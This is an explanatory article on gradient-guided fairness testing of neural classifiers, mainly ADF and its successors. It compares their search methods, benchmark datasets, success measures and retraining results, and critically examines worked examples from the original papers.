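# Gradient-based fairness testing of neural networks and the search for the neurons behind biased decisions

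## Individual discrimination and the first tools that tested for it

Fairness testing is the search for inputs on which decision-making software treats people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race or age that should not matter. The software is usually a classifier, a program trained on past records to sort people into classes, such as good or bad credit, or likely or unlikely to reoffend. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) collected 100 papers on the subject, 89% of which had appeared since 2019.

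In black-box testing, testers have only a classifier's outputs, so they feed it inputs and compare the results. If the classifier is a neural network and they also have its weights, they can do white-box testing, which means computing how each input feature affects the decision, using that to search for unfair cases, and then looking inside the network for the neurons responsible. The earliest fairness testing tools were all black-box, and they did poorly on neural networks.

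### Networks and input gradients

A feedforward network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. The input layer holds one person's features, coded as numbers. Each neuron in a later layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The last layer gives a probability for each label, and the classifier outputs the most probable one. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

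Training software adjusts a network's weights using backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer. Continuing the same procedure to the input layer, with the weights held fixed, gives the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss or an output changes as each input feature changes. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example network with three inputs and no activation functions. Two paths run from the input x₀ to the output y₀, one with weights 0.5 and 0.5, the other with weights 1.0 and 0.2. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45, so raising x₀ by one raises y₀ by 0.45. A tester who wants a larger y₀ would therefore change the input from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0). In a real network, activation functions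 make the relationship nonlinear, so the gradient is reliable only for small steps.

Security researchers were using input gradients before fairness testers were. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer, and the simplest recipe for one is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

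x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, x the input and y its correct label. The method moves every feature by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In a linear model with n input features and weights of average size m, these changes shift the output by εmn, so many small changes can together overturn a decision. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary networks behave linearly enough for this to work on them too. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The method takes a single step and does not search for the smallest change that would work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed for speed rather than optimal results.

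Gender in a data table flips from 0 to 1 rather than changing by a small ε, so fairness testing can use the gradient to move the *other* features to values where that flip changes the decision. Zhang and colleagues built ADF, a gradient-guided tool, on this idea.

### Individual and group fairness

The definition that nearly all of this work uses is short. Let D be the classifier and let x be any input from the domain, meaning any combination of permitted feature values. Then x is a discriminatory instance if there is another input x′ such that

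- x and x′ differ in at least one protected attribute,
- x and x′ agree in every other attribute, and
- D(x) ≠ D(x′).

Two inputs that meet the first two conditions form a counterfactual pair. A classifier is individually fair in this sense if it gives both inputs in every such pair the same label. This can be tested automatically because any difference in labels within a pair is a fault, so nobody has to decide whether the applicant deserved the loan.

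Group fairness compares decision rates across groups. Its simplest version, statistical parity, requires that the same proportion of each group receive favourable decisions. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) defines two scores, one for group discrimination and one for causal discrimination. The group score is the highest approval rate of any group minus the lowest. The causal score is the fraction of inputs whose output changes when only the protected attributes change.

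A network can do well on the group score and badly on the causal score. Suppose a loan network has two inputs, race (green or purple) and savings (high or low). It approves green applicants with high savings and purple applicants with low savings, and rejects everyone else. If half of each group has high savings, the network approves 50% of each group, so the group score is zero. But changing any applicant's race while keeping their savings the same would reverse the decision, so the causal score is 100%.

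Something milder turned up in practice. Among the systems that Galhotra and colleagues tested was a decision tree of a kind that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues reimplemented the method themselves and trained the tree on census data, with gender as the attribute it should not discriminate on. Its group score for gender was 0.52% and its causal score 11.27%. They also proved that the group score can never exceed the causal score when every combination of features counts equally, since a surplus of approvals in one group has to come from inputs whose decision depends on the group. (A few of their own measurements break the rule, such as 8.90% group against 7.20% causal for one system. Sampling error is the likely reason.)

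Because real applicants are not spread evenly over all combinations of attributes, a network can also treat both members of every counterfactual pair the same and still favour one group. A network that receives only income and savings cannot discriminate individually by age, but if older people are richer, it will still approve more of them. Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery did not use race as an input but still left out minority neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues list the weakness of the individual discrimination definition as ignoring links between protected attributes and other features. Critics add that changing one attribute while keeping the rest fixed may describe a person who could not exist.

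### The check and what it costs

Every tool in this line of work runs the same inner loop on each candidate input. It substitutes other values of the protected attributes, runs the classifier on each variant and compares the labels. If any label differs, the candidate is a discriminatory instance. The tools report no false positives under this definition, because the classifier has actually given a different label to at least one variant of each reported instance.

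For one attribute with k possible values, the check needs at most k − 1 extra runs. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) uses a version of the census data in which sex has 2 values, race 5, native country 42 and age 71, so checking each attribute alone takes at most 1, 4, 41 and 70 extra runs. All four attributes together have 2 × 5 × 42 × 71 = 29,820 combinations, and a search that tries a million candidates could need some 30 billion runs. The loop can stop at the first flip, so only candidates that turn out not to discriminate need every run, but for many networks that is most of them. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of runs by sorting numerical attributes such as age into a few bins.

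Testers can also reduce the number of runs by varying the protected attributes one at a time, which needs 116 extra runs in the census case. The pseudocode in Zhang and colleagues' paper does this, although the amount of computation they state is for all combinations. Varying one attribute at a time can miss discrimination that appears only when several attributes change together. For example, if a network approves only purple women, a green man is still rejected when either his race or his gender is changed, but approved when both are. The number of attributes tested also greatly affects the result. For the decision tree above, the causal score was 11.2% for gender alone, 52.5% for gender and race, and 77.2% for gender, race and marital status. Adding an attribute can never lower the score, so figures for different sets of protected attributes are not comparable.

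### Themis: random sampling

Galhotra and colleagues built their scores into a tool called Themis. The user supplies the program, a description of valid inputs, a confidence level and an acceptable error. Themis draws inputs uniformly at random, checks whether the program discriminates on each, and tracks the share p for which it does. After r draws the margin of error is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where z depends on the confidence level, and Themis stops sampling once this margin is within the acceptable error. At 99% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, about 660 draws are enough regardless of the true rate. Themis also stores and reuses results. Once the score for a set of attributes exceeds the user's threshold, Themis skips every larger set containing those attributes, which cut the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average.

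This is a sound way to measure how common discrimination is, but a slow way to collect the thousands of examples that developers want to add to the training data for retraining. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) found in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* that only 0.35% of random inputs to a small neural network trained on census data were discriminatory with respect to gender. Collecting 10,000 discriminatory inputs at random took over an hour and a half. A rate this low also takes more samples to measure, because a margin of error of five percentage points is too wide to be useful. Narrowing it to a tenth of a point takes around 23,000 draws.

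### Aequitas: searching near what has already turned up

Classifiers tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the neighbours of a discriminatory instance are likely to be discriminatory too. Aequitas, the tool by Udeshi and colleagues, therefore searches in two phases, an arrangement that later tools kept. In the global phase it samples inputs at random, like Themis, until it has some discriminatory instances. In the local phase it takes each of these in turn, picks an unprotected attribute, moves it up or down by one, checks the new instance for discrimination, and repeats from there.

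The local phase uses one set of probabilities to choose which attribute to change and another to choose the direction of the change. In the most elaborate version, a change that produces another discriminatory instance makes the same attribute and direction slightly more likely to be chosen next time, while a failed change makes that direction less likely.

Udeshi and colleagues ran this version on six classifiers trained on census data, with gender as the protected attribute. For a support vector machine designed to be fair, the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory rose from 3.45% under random sampling to 70.32%. For the neural network, the share rose eightfold but stayed low, going from 0.35% to 2.90%, and the time for 10,000 instances fell to three and a half minutes.

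Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the probabilities Aequitas uses to choose how to change an input. Aequitas sets them up once and carries them over from one starting instance to the next, so all inputs share a single distribution. Suppose that raising working hours keeps one person inside a discriminatory region. Aequitas then becomes more likely to raise working hours for everyone who follows, including people whom that change moves out of such a region. What it learns from one input carries over to others in a linear model, because the weights are the same everywhere, but in a deep network a feature's influence can vary from input to input.

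Their rerun of Aequitas on six-layer networks fits this account. On the census data with gender as the protected attribute, 1,000 attempts in the global phase yielded 37 discriminatory instances. Both phases together produced 32,148 distinct inputs, of which 2,930 (9%) were discriminatory. The local phase produced fewer new inputs and more duplicates as it went through more starting instances. The experiment does not separate the effect of the shared distribution from that of the random start, but the yield of 37 in 1,000 shows that the random start alone seriously limited the search.

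### Symbolic Generation: explaining the network, then solving for new inputs

Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, borrowed from a technique for testing ordinary programs. Symbolic execution records the conditions that a program's input satisfied on its way through the code, negates one of them, and asks a constraint solver for an input that meets the new list. It will then take a different path. A neural network has no such readable path, so the method, now usually called Symbolic Generation or SG, substitutes an approximation:

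1. Take a starting record from the training data, rotating among clusters so that the starts are varied, and run the discrimination check on it.
2. Use LIME, a tool that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour nearby, and build a small decision tree from the result. The record's path through the tree is a list of conditions, for example "loan longer than two years" and "low savings".
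3. If the record is discriminatory, negate one condition in which the tree has little confidence, keep the others, and solve for a new input. Such a condition probably matters little to the decision, so the discrimination is likely to survive.
4. Also negate conditions in which the tree has high confidence, dropping those that come after, to reach different parts of the input space.
5. Put the new inputs in a queue, with those from step 3 in front, and repeat.

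Agarwal and colleagues found that Themis was counting duplicates and corrected its code before comparing it with SG. Over 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, 30.3% of the inputs that SG generated were discriminatory, against 6.4% for Themis. All the classifiers tested were logistic regressions, which are linear models, so the result did not establish anything about deep networks.

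Zhang and colleagues ran that test with their own reimplementation of SG because the original code was not public. SG was slow because every step needs a fresh explanation and a call to the solver. In 500 seconds it produced between 1,290 and 3,202 distinct inputs, or three to six a second, while ADF produced between 5,771 and 22,977. SG's inputs were discriminatory almost as often as ADF's, averaging 41.5% on six-layer networks compared with 42.8% for ADF. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that LIME's approximation is inaccurate for deep networks, which is plausible but hard to reconcile with such a high success rate.

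### The common test bed

Most of the evidence on these tools and their successors comes from four tables of personal data.

| Dataset | Records | Label to predict | Usual protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income (also called Adult) | 32,561 | Income above $50,000 | Age, race, gender |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age, gender |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | Whether a client takes a term deposit | Age |
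| COMPAS | Over 7,000 | Risk of reoffending | Race |

The census records date from 1994. German Credit stores gender and marital status in a single column, as Galhotra and colleagues note, so flipping "gender" can change both.

The networks are small. A typical one has five hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons, with about 4,000 parameters. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari still used this design in 2026 because earlier studies had, but other papers use different ones. *FairNeuron* (2022) uses three hidden layers of 32 or 128 neurons, and the largest of 25 networks that *FairQuant* (2024) reused from an earlier verification study had 200 hidden neurons. Results from different papers on "the Census network" therefore often concern different networks.

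The German Credit results need particular care. Zhang and colleagues report 100% accuracy on a 600-record version, as does *TESTSGD* (2022), which follows the same configuration. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari's network reached 68.5% on the full dataset. Perfect accuracy on so few records suggests that the network has memorised them, and its behaviour on inputs that fall between them may be largely arbitrary.

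### Three measures of success

The simplest measure is the number of distinct discriminatory instances a tool finds, which matters if the aim is to gather material for retraining. However, this count depends heavily on the time or number of attempts allowed, and it does not measure how varied the instances are. In one run on German Credit, SG found 598 discriminatory instances among 1,000 inputs. Only one came from the training data, and the search around it generated the other 597, so a developer who saw only the total might mistake them for 598 separate problems.

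The success rate is the share of distinct generated inputs that turn out to be discriminatory. It measures how well a tool targets discriminatory inputs and allows comparison between fast and slow tools, but it does not measure how discriminatory the network is. In Udeshi and colleagues' study, the rate for the fair support vector machine rose from 3.45% to 70.32% because they changed the search, while the model stayed the same. A tool can also raise its rate by staying close to discriminatory inputs it has already found.

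The sampled discrimination rate, the percentage of discriminatory instances among randomly sampled inputs, is the relevant figure for the network itself. It does not depend on any search, so it can show whether a repair worked. To test retraining as a repair, Udeshi and colleagues averaged the rate over hundreds of samples of 1,000 inputs, retrained each classifier with some of the instances Aequitas had found, and sampled again. The neural network's rate fell from 0.39% to 0.28%, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. A single sample of 1,000 could not have shown this drop, since its standard error at such rates is about 0.2 percentage points, which is larger than the drop itself.

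The rate still depends on where the samples come from. Uniform sampling gives a very unusual combination of age, job and income the same weight as a common one, so a network could have a low rate overall and a high one among the people who apply. Like the other two measures, the rate also counts changed labels and ignores the size of the change in probability. Changing an applicant's gender therefore counts as discrimination if it moves the probability of approval from 0.51 to 0.49, but not if it moves it from 0.95 to 0.55.

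## ADF: following the gradient to discriminatory pairs

ADF, the Adversarial Discrimination Finder, has the same two phases as Aequitas but uses the network's gradients at each input to guide its moves. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ADF for tables of personal data, and the 2021 journal version extended it to text. The first paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at ICSE 2020, a software engineering conference. Several later tools are modifications of ADF.

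### The global phase

ADF starts from real records, whereas Aequitas starts from random inputs. It groups the training data into clusters of similar records with k-means, a standard algorithm, and takes its starting records, or seeds, from each cluster in turn so that they come from different parts of the data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, give the number of clusters as four. For a seed x with label y, the search then runs as follows:

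1. Check whether x is a discriminatory instance. If it is, save it and go on to the next seed.
2. If not, list every input that differs from x only in protected attributes. From these, pick the x′ whose probability for label y is furthest from that of x.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for label y twice, once at x (call it g) and once at x′ (call it g′).
4. Compare the signs of g and g′ for each unprotected attribute. Where both are positive, raise the attribute by 1. Where both are negative, lower it by 1. Where they disagree, leave it alone.
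5. Clip any value that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value, and return to step 1 with the new x.

ADF stops searching from a seed after ten rounds. According to Wang and colleagues, if there is a discriminatory instance near the seed, the search usually finds it in fewer than five.

Raising the loss for the current label pushes an input towards the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to the other. Step 4 pushes both members of the pair the same way, which still separates them because they usually start at different distances from the boundary.

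Suppose a loan network has one unprotected input, savings in thousands, and computes a score of savings − 3.5 for men and savings − 4.5 for women. The logistic function turns the score into a probability of approval, and the network approves anyone above 0.5. The seed is a man with savings of 6.

| Savings | Man's probability | Woman's probability | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.82 | Both approved |
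| 5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | Both approved |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Man approved, woman rejected |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.18 | Both rejected |

At savings of 6, the gradient of the loss for "approve" is about −0.08 for the man and −0.18 for the woman. Both are negative, so ADF lowers savings to 5, and then to 4, where it finds a discriminatory instance and stops. If the step were 3 instead of 1, the search would jump from 6 to 3 and miss it. The search would also fail if the two boundaries were at 3.5 and 3.7, because no whole number lies between them and both people would cross in the same step. Step 2 reduces that risk by choosing the counterfactual with the largest difference in output. An ordinary adversarial attack on x would not use x′.

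Zhang and colleagues justify step 4 differently. They aim to widen the gap between the two outputs, and they argue that where the gradients have the same sign, the difference between the gradients is zero, so the gap is probably at a local minimum and any move will widen it. But gradients with the same sign can differ, as −0.08 and −0.18 do. The most direct way to widen the gap would be to move the attributes on which the signs disagree, since that pushes one member of the pair towards the boundary and the other away from it, but ADF leaves those attributes alone. The rule makes more sense as a way to move the pair to the boundary, checking at every step whether only one member has crossed.

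The label y is also in doubt. Zhang and colleagues define it as the seed's true label. Taken literally, this sends the search the wrong way whenever the network misclassifies the seed, because raising the loss for the true label then moves the pair further from the decision boundary. Their Census network is right 88.15% of the time, so this could affect about one seed in eight. Using the network's predicted label would avoid the problem.

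### The local phase

By the local phase the pair already has two different labels, so the aim is now to change the input *without* changing either label. ADF therefore prefers attributes that have little influence on the output. For each unprotected attribute i it computes

wᵢ = 1 / (|gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|)

and divides by the sum of all the weights to get a probability. Protected attributes get a probability of zero. ADF draws one attribute at random with these probabilities, moves it up or down by 1 with equal chance, clips, and checks the result. In the main experiments it does this 1,000 times for each instance from the global phase.

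The formula uses both gradients because either member of the pair could cross the decision boundary and end the disagreement. Unlike Aequitas, ADF also recomputes the probabilities for each new input.

A drawback is that the search mostly changes the features that least affect the network's decision. Many of the instances it collects will therefore be near-copies of each other that differ in something irrelevant to the decision, as in the paper's own example.

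### A worked example from the Census data

The example uses a network trained on Census Income, with gender as the protected attribute. Each person is a list of 13 whole-number codes. The ninth is gender (0 for female, 1 for male), the twelfth is weekly working hours and the last is native country. The seed is

x = [4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 40, 100]

and its counterfactual x′ has a 0 in the ninth place. Both get the same label, so ADF computes the two gradients and compares their signs. Zhang and colleagues print this direction vector:

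[0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, **1**, 0, 0, 1, −1]

Adding it to x gives [4, 1, 6, 6, −1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0, 41, 99]. Three of these values are out of range, and after clipping the result is

[4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 41, 39]

This man and the woman who matches him in everything else get different labels, so the global phase has succeeded after one step.

The direction vector has a 1 in the gender position, although the pseudocode loops only over unprotected attributes and should leave a 0 there. The 1 may be a misprint. It has no effect in this case, because clipping brings gender back from 2 to 1, but it would have changed a female seed to male. The discrimination check would still be sound, since it tries every value of gender, but the search would be changing a protected attribute.

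The last entry is more of a problem. The 40 countries have codes 0 to 39, and 100 means the country is missing. The gradient step would have lowered the code from 100 to 99, but clipping set it to 39. This changed the code by 61 instead of 1 and turned a person of unknown origin into a person from country 39. Four other attributes changed by 1 each, so we can't tell from the example whether the pair got different predictions because of those changes or because of the jump in country code. Since ADF clips every entry at every step, the same thing will happen to any seed with a missing country, whatever its gradients are.

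This happens because the network receives category codes as if they were quantities. Moving from 40 to 41 working hours is a small change in a person's life, but moving from country 38 to country 39 is not small in the same sense, because the numbering is arbitrary. Although the gradient correctly describes how the network responds to the code, a numerically nearby input may describe a very different person.

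For the local phase, ADF uses the gradients of the new pair to set the probability of changing each attribute. Working hours get 0.612, native country 0.131, gender 0, and the other ten attributes at most 0.075 each. About three out of four moves from this pair will therefore change either working hours or country. Here ADF picks working hours and lowers them from 41 to 40. The result is still discriminatory and counts as a new instance, although only the working hours differ, by one hour.

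### Results on tabular data

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Aequitas on six-layer networks trained on three datasets. Each tool made 1,000 attempts in the global phase (600 on German Credit), then 1,000 local attempts around every instance that phase found.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Aequitas, global phase | ADF, global phase | Aequitas, both phases | ADF, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
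| Census, age | 101 | 658 | 6,045 | 256,980 |
| Census, race | 95 | 456 | 4,737 | 139,179 |
| Census, gender | 37 | 334 | 2,930 | 47,644 |
| Bank, age | 43 | 872 | 8,949 | 364,758 |
| Credit, age | 175 | 594 | 38,479 | 233,664 |
| Credit, gender | 47 | 451 | 4,996 | 73,497 |

On average ADF found 25 times as many discriminatory instances. Its success rate was 40.89%, against 18.22% for Aequitas.

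The factor of 25 comes partly from the set-up. Each success in the global phase gives a tool another 1,000 local attempts, so for gender on Census ADF had about 334,000 local attempts and Aequitas about 37,000. ADF found an average of 143 instances per global success, and Aequitas found 79. The global phase therefore accounts for a factor of nine in ADF's sixteenfold advantage in that row, and the local phase for a factor of less than two.

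"Nine times as many in the global phase" overstates what the gradient contributes, because Aequitas draws one input per attempt while ADF can check up to ten versions of each seed. The yields of Aequitas's random sampling agree with the sampled discrimination rates that Zhang and colleagues measured separately, such as 3.14% for gender on Census. At that rate, a random search with ten draws per attempt would succeed in about 27% of attempts, compared with 33% for ADF. For race on Census, where the sampled rate was 9.75%, it would succeed in about 64%, compared with 46% for ADF. ADF's advantage is clear on Bank Marketing, where the figures would be 38% for random search and 87% for ADF. This arithmetic somewhat overstates random search's relative performance because ADF stops as soon as it succeeds. ADF also benefits from starting from real people.

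Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a separate experiment on the local phase, giving ADF, Aequitas and Symbolic Generation (SG) the same starting instances and 1,000 attempts around each one. For gender on Census, ADF produced 321 discriminatory instances, SG 210 and Aequitas 189. Averaged over the six combinations of dataset and attribute, ADF found about 2.5 times as many as Aequitas and 1.3 times as many as SG. ADF's total also grew steadily as it worked through more starting instances, while Aequitas's did not. This experiment is the paper's best evidence that gradients computed for each input guide the search better than one shared set of probabilities.

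ADF and SG were compared over a fixed 500 seconds because SG mixes its two phases and has no separate global stage to match. ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory instances on average, entirely because it was faster. For gender on Census, it found 4,164 against SG's 280. Zhang and colleagues note that ADF also had the higher average success rate, but their counts show SG slightly ahead in five of the six cases. The exception is age on German Credit, where ADF reached 68% and SG 57% on the network with the suspicious 100% accuracy.

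To collect 1,000 discriminatory instances for gender on Census, ADF took 79 seconds, Aequitas 158 and SG 2,128. Across all six cases, ADF took on average 49% as long as Aequitas and 15% as long as SG. But ADF was much slower than Aequitas when Wang and colleagues later reran the tools on other hardware and more datasets. Their own tool generated instances 71% faster than ADF but 28% slower than Aequitas. However, Aequitas's speed was very unstable, and it still found far fewer instances in total.

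Each success in the global phase multiplies the final count, so better seeds should help any tool of this type. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) argue that ADF picks seeds at random within each cluster, so few of them are discriminatory to begin with. They train a second model on the same records with the protected attributes altered, and run the discrimination check on records where the two models disagree. They then cluster the discriminatory records by which features drove the decision and draw seeds from each cluster in turn. With these seeds, four existing tools, including ADF, found an average of 3,038 discriminatory instances, up from 1,803.

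### Extending the search to text

A website comment has no fixed list of attributes, and its words can't be changed by adding 1, as numbers can. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each word as an attribute. They compiled lists of words for religion, country, ethnicity and race, with 160 entries for country alone, and they treat any word on the relevant list as protected. To check for discrimination, they replace a protected word with the others on its list and see whether the label changes.

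The networks they tested classify comments by toxicity. One dataset has about 127,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and the other has about 313,000 from a competition run by Jigsaw and Google. For each dataset they trained two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process a text word by word. Accuracy was between 85.8% and 90.7%. Before a word enters the network, an embedding converts it into 50 numbers, chosen so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. The input gradient for a word is therefore also a list of 50 numbers.

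As with tables, the global phase picks the replacement for the protected word that changes the output most. It computes gradients for both versions of the comment and selects the unprotected word whose gradients differ most between them. For tables, it instead looks for attributes on which the gradients agree. It then replaces the selected word with one of the ten words with the most similar embeddings, choosing the one that best matches the direction of the gradient. A slower variant, based on an attack called HotFlip, tries swapping every word for each of its ten neighbours and picks the swap whose estimated effects on the two versions differ most. The local phase picks words with little influence and replaces each with a random neighbour.

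Zhang and colleagues measured the global phase on up to 1,000 comments for each of 16 combinations of dataset, network and protected attribute. ADF turned 4.4 times as many comments into discriminatory instances as random substitution did, and 22% more than the attack it builds on, which uses only one version of the comment instead of a pair. So most of the improvement over random substitution comes from using a gradient, and a smaller part from using the pair. The tabular experiments compare ADF only with Aequitas and SG, so they do not show how much the pair contributes on tabular data. The HotFlip variant of ADF found 4,947 instances in total, compared with 2,105 for the standard version, but each step took nearly five times as long.

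In the local phase, 91.7% of the distinct texts that ADF generated were discriminatory, compared with 82.7% for random substitution. Once a comment is discriminatory, swapping almost any word for a similar one keeps it discriminatory, and the gradient adds only nine percentage points. ADF found 2.68 times as many discriminatory instances, but it also started from more comments. For the country attribute on the Wikipedia LSTM, for example, ADF started from 162 comments and random substitution from 60.

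Gradients also take longer to compute here, because the computation has to work back through every word of the comment. In one of the LSTM networks, computing a gradient took 0.454 seconds in the global phase, and the rest of the step took 0.060 seconds. ADF took about 20 minutes on average to collect 5,000 instances. Random substitution took about 18.5 minutes and was faster in 10 of the 16 cases.

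### Is "Jews" an unprotected word?

The paper's example is a Wikipedia comment complaining that a list only gives ammunition to racists, and that some racist invented many of its terms for Jews and African Americans. The protected attribute is ethnicity. Replacing "African" with "Latino" changes the output most but leaves the label the same, so ADF looks for an unprotected word to change and selects "Jews". It replaces this with "gypsies", one of the ten nearest words, which also include "christians", "nazis", "muslims" and "germans". The new comment is discriminatory. In the local phase, ADF changes "many" to "several", and the comment is still discriminatory.

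"Jews" names an ethnic and religious group, so it seems wrong to treat it as an unprotected word in a test for ethnic discrimination. ADF does so only because the word was not on the list of protected words for ethnicity.

The pair that ADF reports still satisfies the definition, because the network gives different labels to two texts that differ in only one ethnic term. Both versions of the final comment contain "Gypsies", and one has "African" where the other has "Latino". But the claim that a neutral edit produced this pair does not hold. The search changed which people the comment is about, replacing their name with "Gypsies", a word that many Roma consider offensive and that could by itself affect a toxicity score.

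The gap in the list can also hide discrimination. If swapping "Jews" for "Gypsies" in the original comment changes the label, that comment was already discriminatory, and the check missed it because it never tried the swap. Zhang and colleagues accept that a complete list is nearly impossible. They mention that "black" and "white" can be colours or races, and that gender appears in "actor" and "actress" and in "male" and "female".

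The checks on the quality of the generated text do not establish that the edits preserve its meaning. ADF changed an average of 3.13 words per comment, 13.55% fewer than random substitution, and its texts scored closer to the originals on four other measures of similarity. But these measure how much a text has changed, and replacing "Jews" with "nazis" would also count as a change of one word. The method needs edits like "many" to "several", and choosing a word with a similar embedding does not guarantee one.

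### Retraining on the instances found

Like Udeshi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used the instances they found to repair the network. They added a random 5% of these instances to the training data and retrained the network, averaging the results over five repetitions. A generated person has no recorded income or credit history, so a majority vote determines each label.

For tabular data they measured the sampled discrimination rate before and after, in percent:

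| Dataset and protected attribute | Before | After, with ADF | After, with SG | After, with Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 10.88 | 2.26 | 2.41 | 4.03 |
| Census, race | 9.75 | 6.15 | 6.89 | 7.05 |
| Census, gender | 3.14 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Bank, age | 4.60 | 1.19 | 2.04 | 1.68 |
| Credit, age | 27.93 | 12.05 | 13.19 | 13.91 |
| Credit, gender | 7.68 | 3.93 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

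Retraining reduced discrimination by an average of 57.2% with ADF's instances, 49.1% with SG's and 45.1% with Aequitas's. This is good evidence that retraining reduced discrimination across the input space, but weaker evidence that ADF's instances are better training material, because ADF may also have supplied more of them. If the 5% came from the main runs, ADF supplied about 2,400 examples for gender on Census and Aequitas about 150. Discrimination there fell to 1.65% with ADF's examples and 2.33% with Aequitas's.

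For age on German Credit, 5% would add more than 11,000 generated people to 600 real ones. A network trained on that mixture may have learned mostly from the voted labels. Zhang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the retrained networks, which matters because a network that gives everyone the same answer has a discrimination rate of zero.

Random sampling does not work for text because random strings of words are meaningless, so Zhang and colleagues ran ADF on the test data to generate a separate set of discriminatory texts, about 156,000 per case on average. After retraining, an average of 60.2% of these texts were no longer discriminatory, with a range from 40.4% to 72.4%.

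That figure looks close to the 57.2% for tables, but it comes from a much easier test. The original network failed on every text in the set, so the number of failures can only go down. The test also doesn't count any new discrimination that retraining introduces elsewhere. Some of these texts lie so near the decision boundary that training the same network again from a different random start would probably fix them, and the experiment doesn't control for this.

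Zhang and colleagues also compared retraining with certified training, a method from research on adversarial examples. It computes an upper limit on the loss under any permitted word substitution and trains the network to lower that limit. When the limit for a text is low enough, no permitted substitution can change the label. On the same test sets, certified training fixed 61.0% of the discriminatory texts on average, almost the same share as retraining. Retraining did better on the LSTMs (65.7% against 58.4%), while certified training did better on the GRUs (63.5% against 54.8%).

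Certified training covers all the listed words in one run, without searching for discriminatory instances. But 39% of the texts still changed label afterwards, so it cannot have proved that their labels would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues argue for testing because it also measures how biased the original network was, which certified training does not.

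## EIDIG and MAFT: cheaper gradients and estimated gradients

ADF computes two new gradients at every step of its search. Two later tools keep its two phases and change how they obtain the gradients. *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) introduced EIDIG, which computes gradients less often and skips part of the calculation. MAFT, by Wang and colleagues, estimates the gradients from the network's outputs without using its internals.

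### What EIDIG changed

MAFT copies EIDIG's search except for the source of the gradient, so Wang and colleagues' pseudocode describes both tools. The search departs from ADF's in three places:

- EIDIG differentiates the probability that the network gives to its current label, where ADF differentiates the loss. An earlier adversarial attack, JSMA, also used output gradients.
- In the global phase, EIDIG adds momentum, which means that gradients from earlier steps influence the next move.
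- In the local phase, EIDIG reuses a gradient for several steps before computing a new one.

For momentum, EIDIG keeps a running total G for each member of the counterfactual pair. At each step it halves the old total and adds the new gradient g:

G ← 0.5 · G + g

After three steps, the total is g₃ + 0.5g₂ + 0.25g₁. EIDIG then compares the signs of the two totals for each attribute, just as ADF compares the signs of the two latest gradients. Wang and colleagues report that EIDIG performs best when the factor is 0.5.

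Momentum can get a search out of a loop. Suppose, for both members of a pair, the gradient of the current label's probability with respect to savings is 0.20 at savings of 6, −0.08 at 5 and 0.10 at 4. ADF lowers savings from 6 to 5, then raises it back to 6 because the gradient at 5 is negative. Its global phase makes no random choices once it has a seed, so it alternates between 5 and 6 until its ten rounds run out. EIDIG's total at 5 is 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.02, which is still positive, so EIDIG lowers savings to 4 and keeps lowering it.

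In the local phase, the gradients determine how likely each attribute is to change. The inputs move only slightly from step to step, so these probabilities should stay roughly right for a while, and EIDIG recalculates them after five steps. In the pseudocode, these must be five successful steps in a row. When an attempt fails to produce a discriminatory instance, the search returns to its starting instance, restores the probabilities it had there and restarts the count. If attempts succeed independently of one another, EIDIG recalculates about once every 7 attempts at a 90% success rate and about once every 62 at 50%. At the lower rate, nearly the whole search uses gradients from the starting instance.

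### Two gradients with one direction

Take a network with one output. Let z be its score, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability of label 1 (the sigmoid function of z), and y the label, 0 or 1. The cross-entropy loss is

J = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Differentiating with respect to z gives dp/dz = p(1 − p) and dJ/dz = p − y. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the input are

∇p = p(1 − p) · ∇z

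∇J = (p − y) · ∇z

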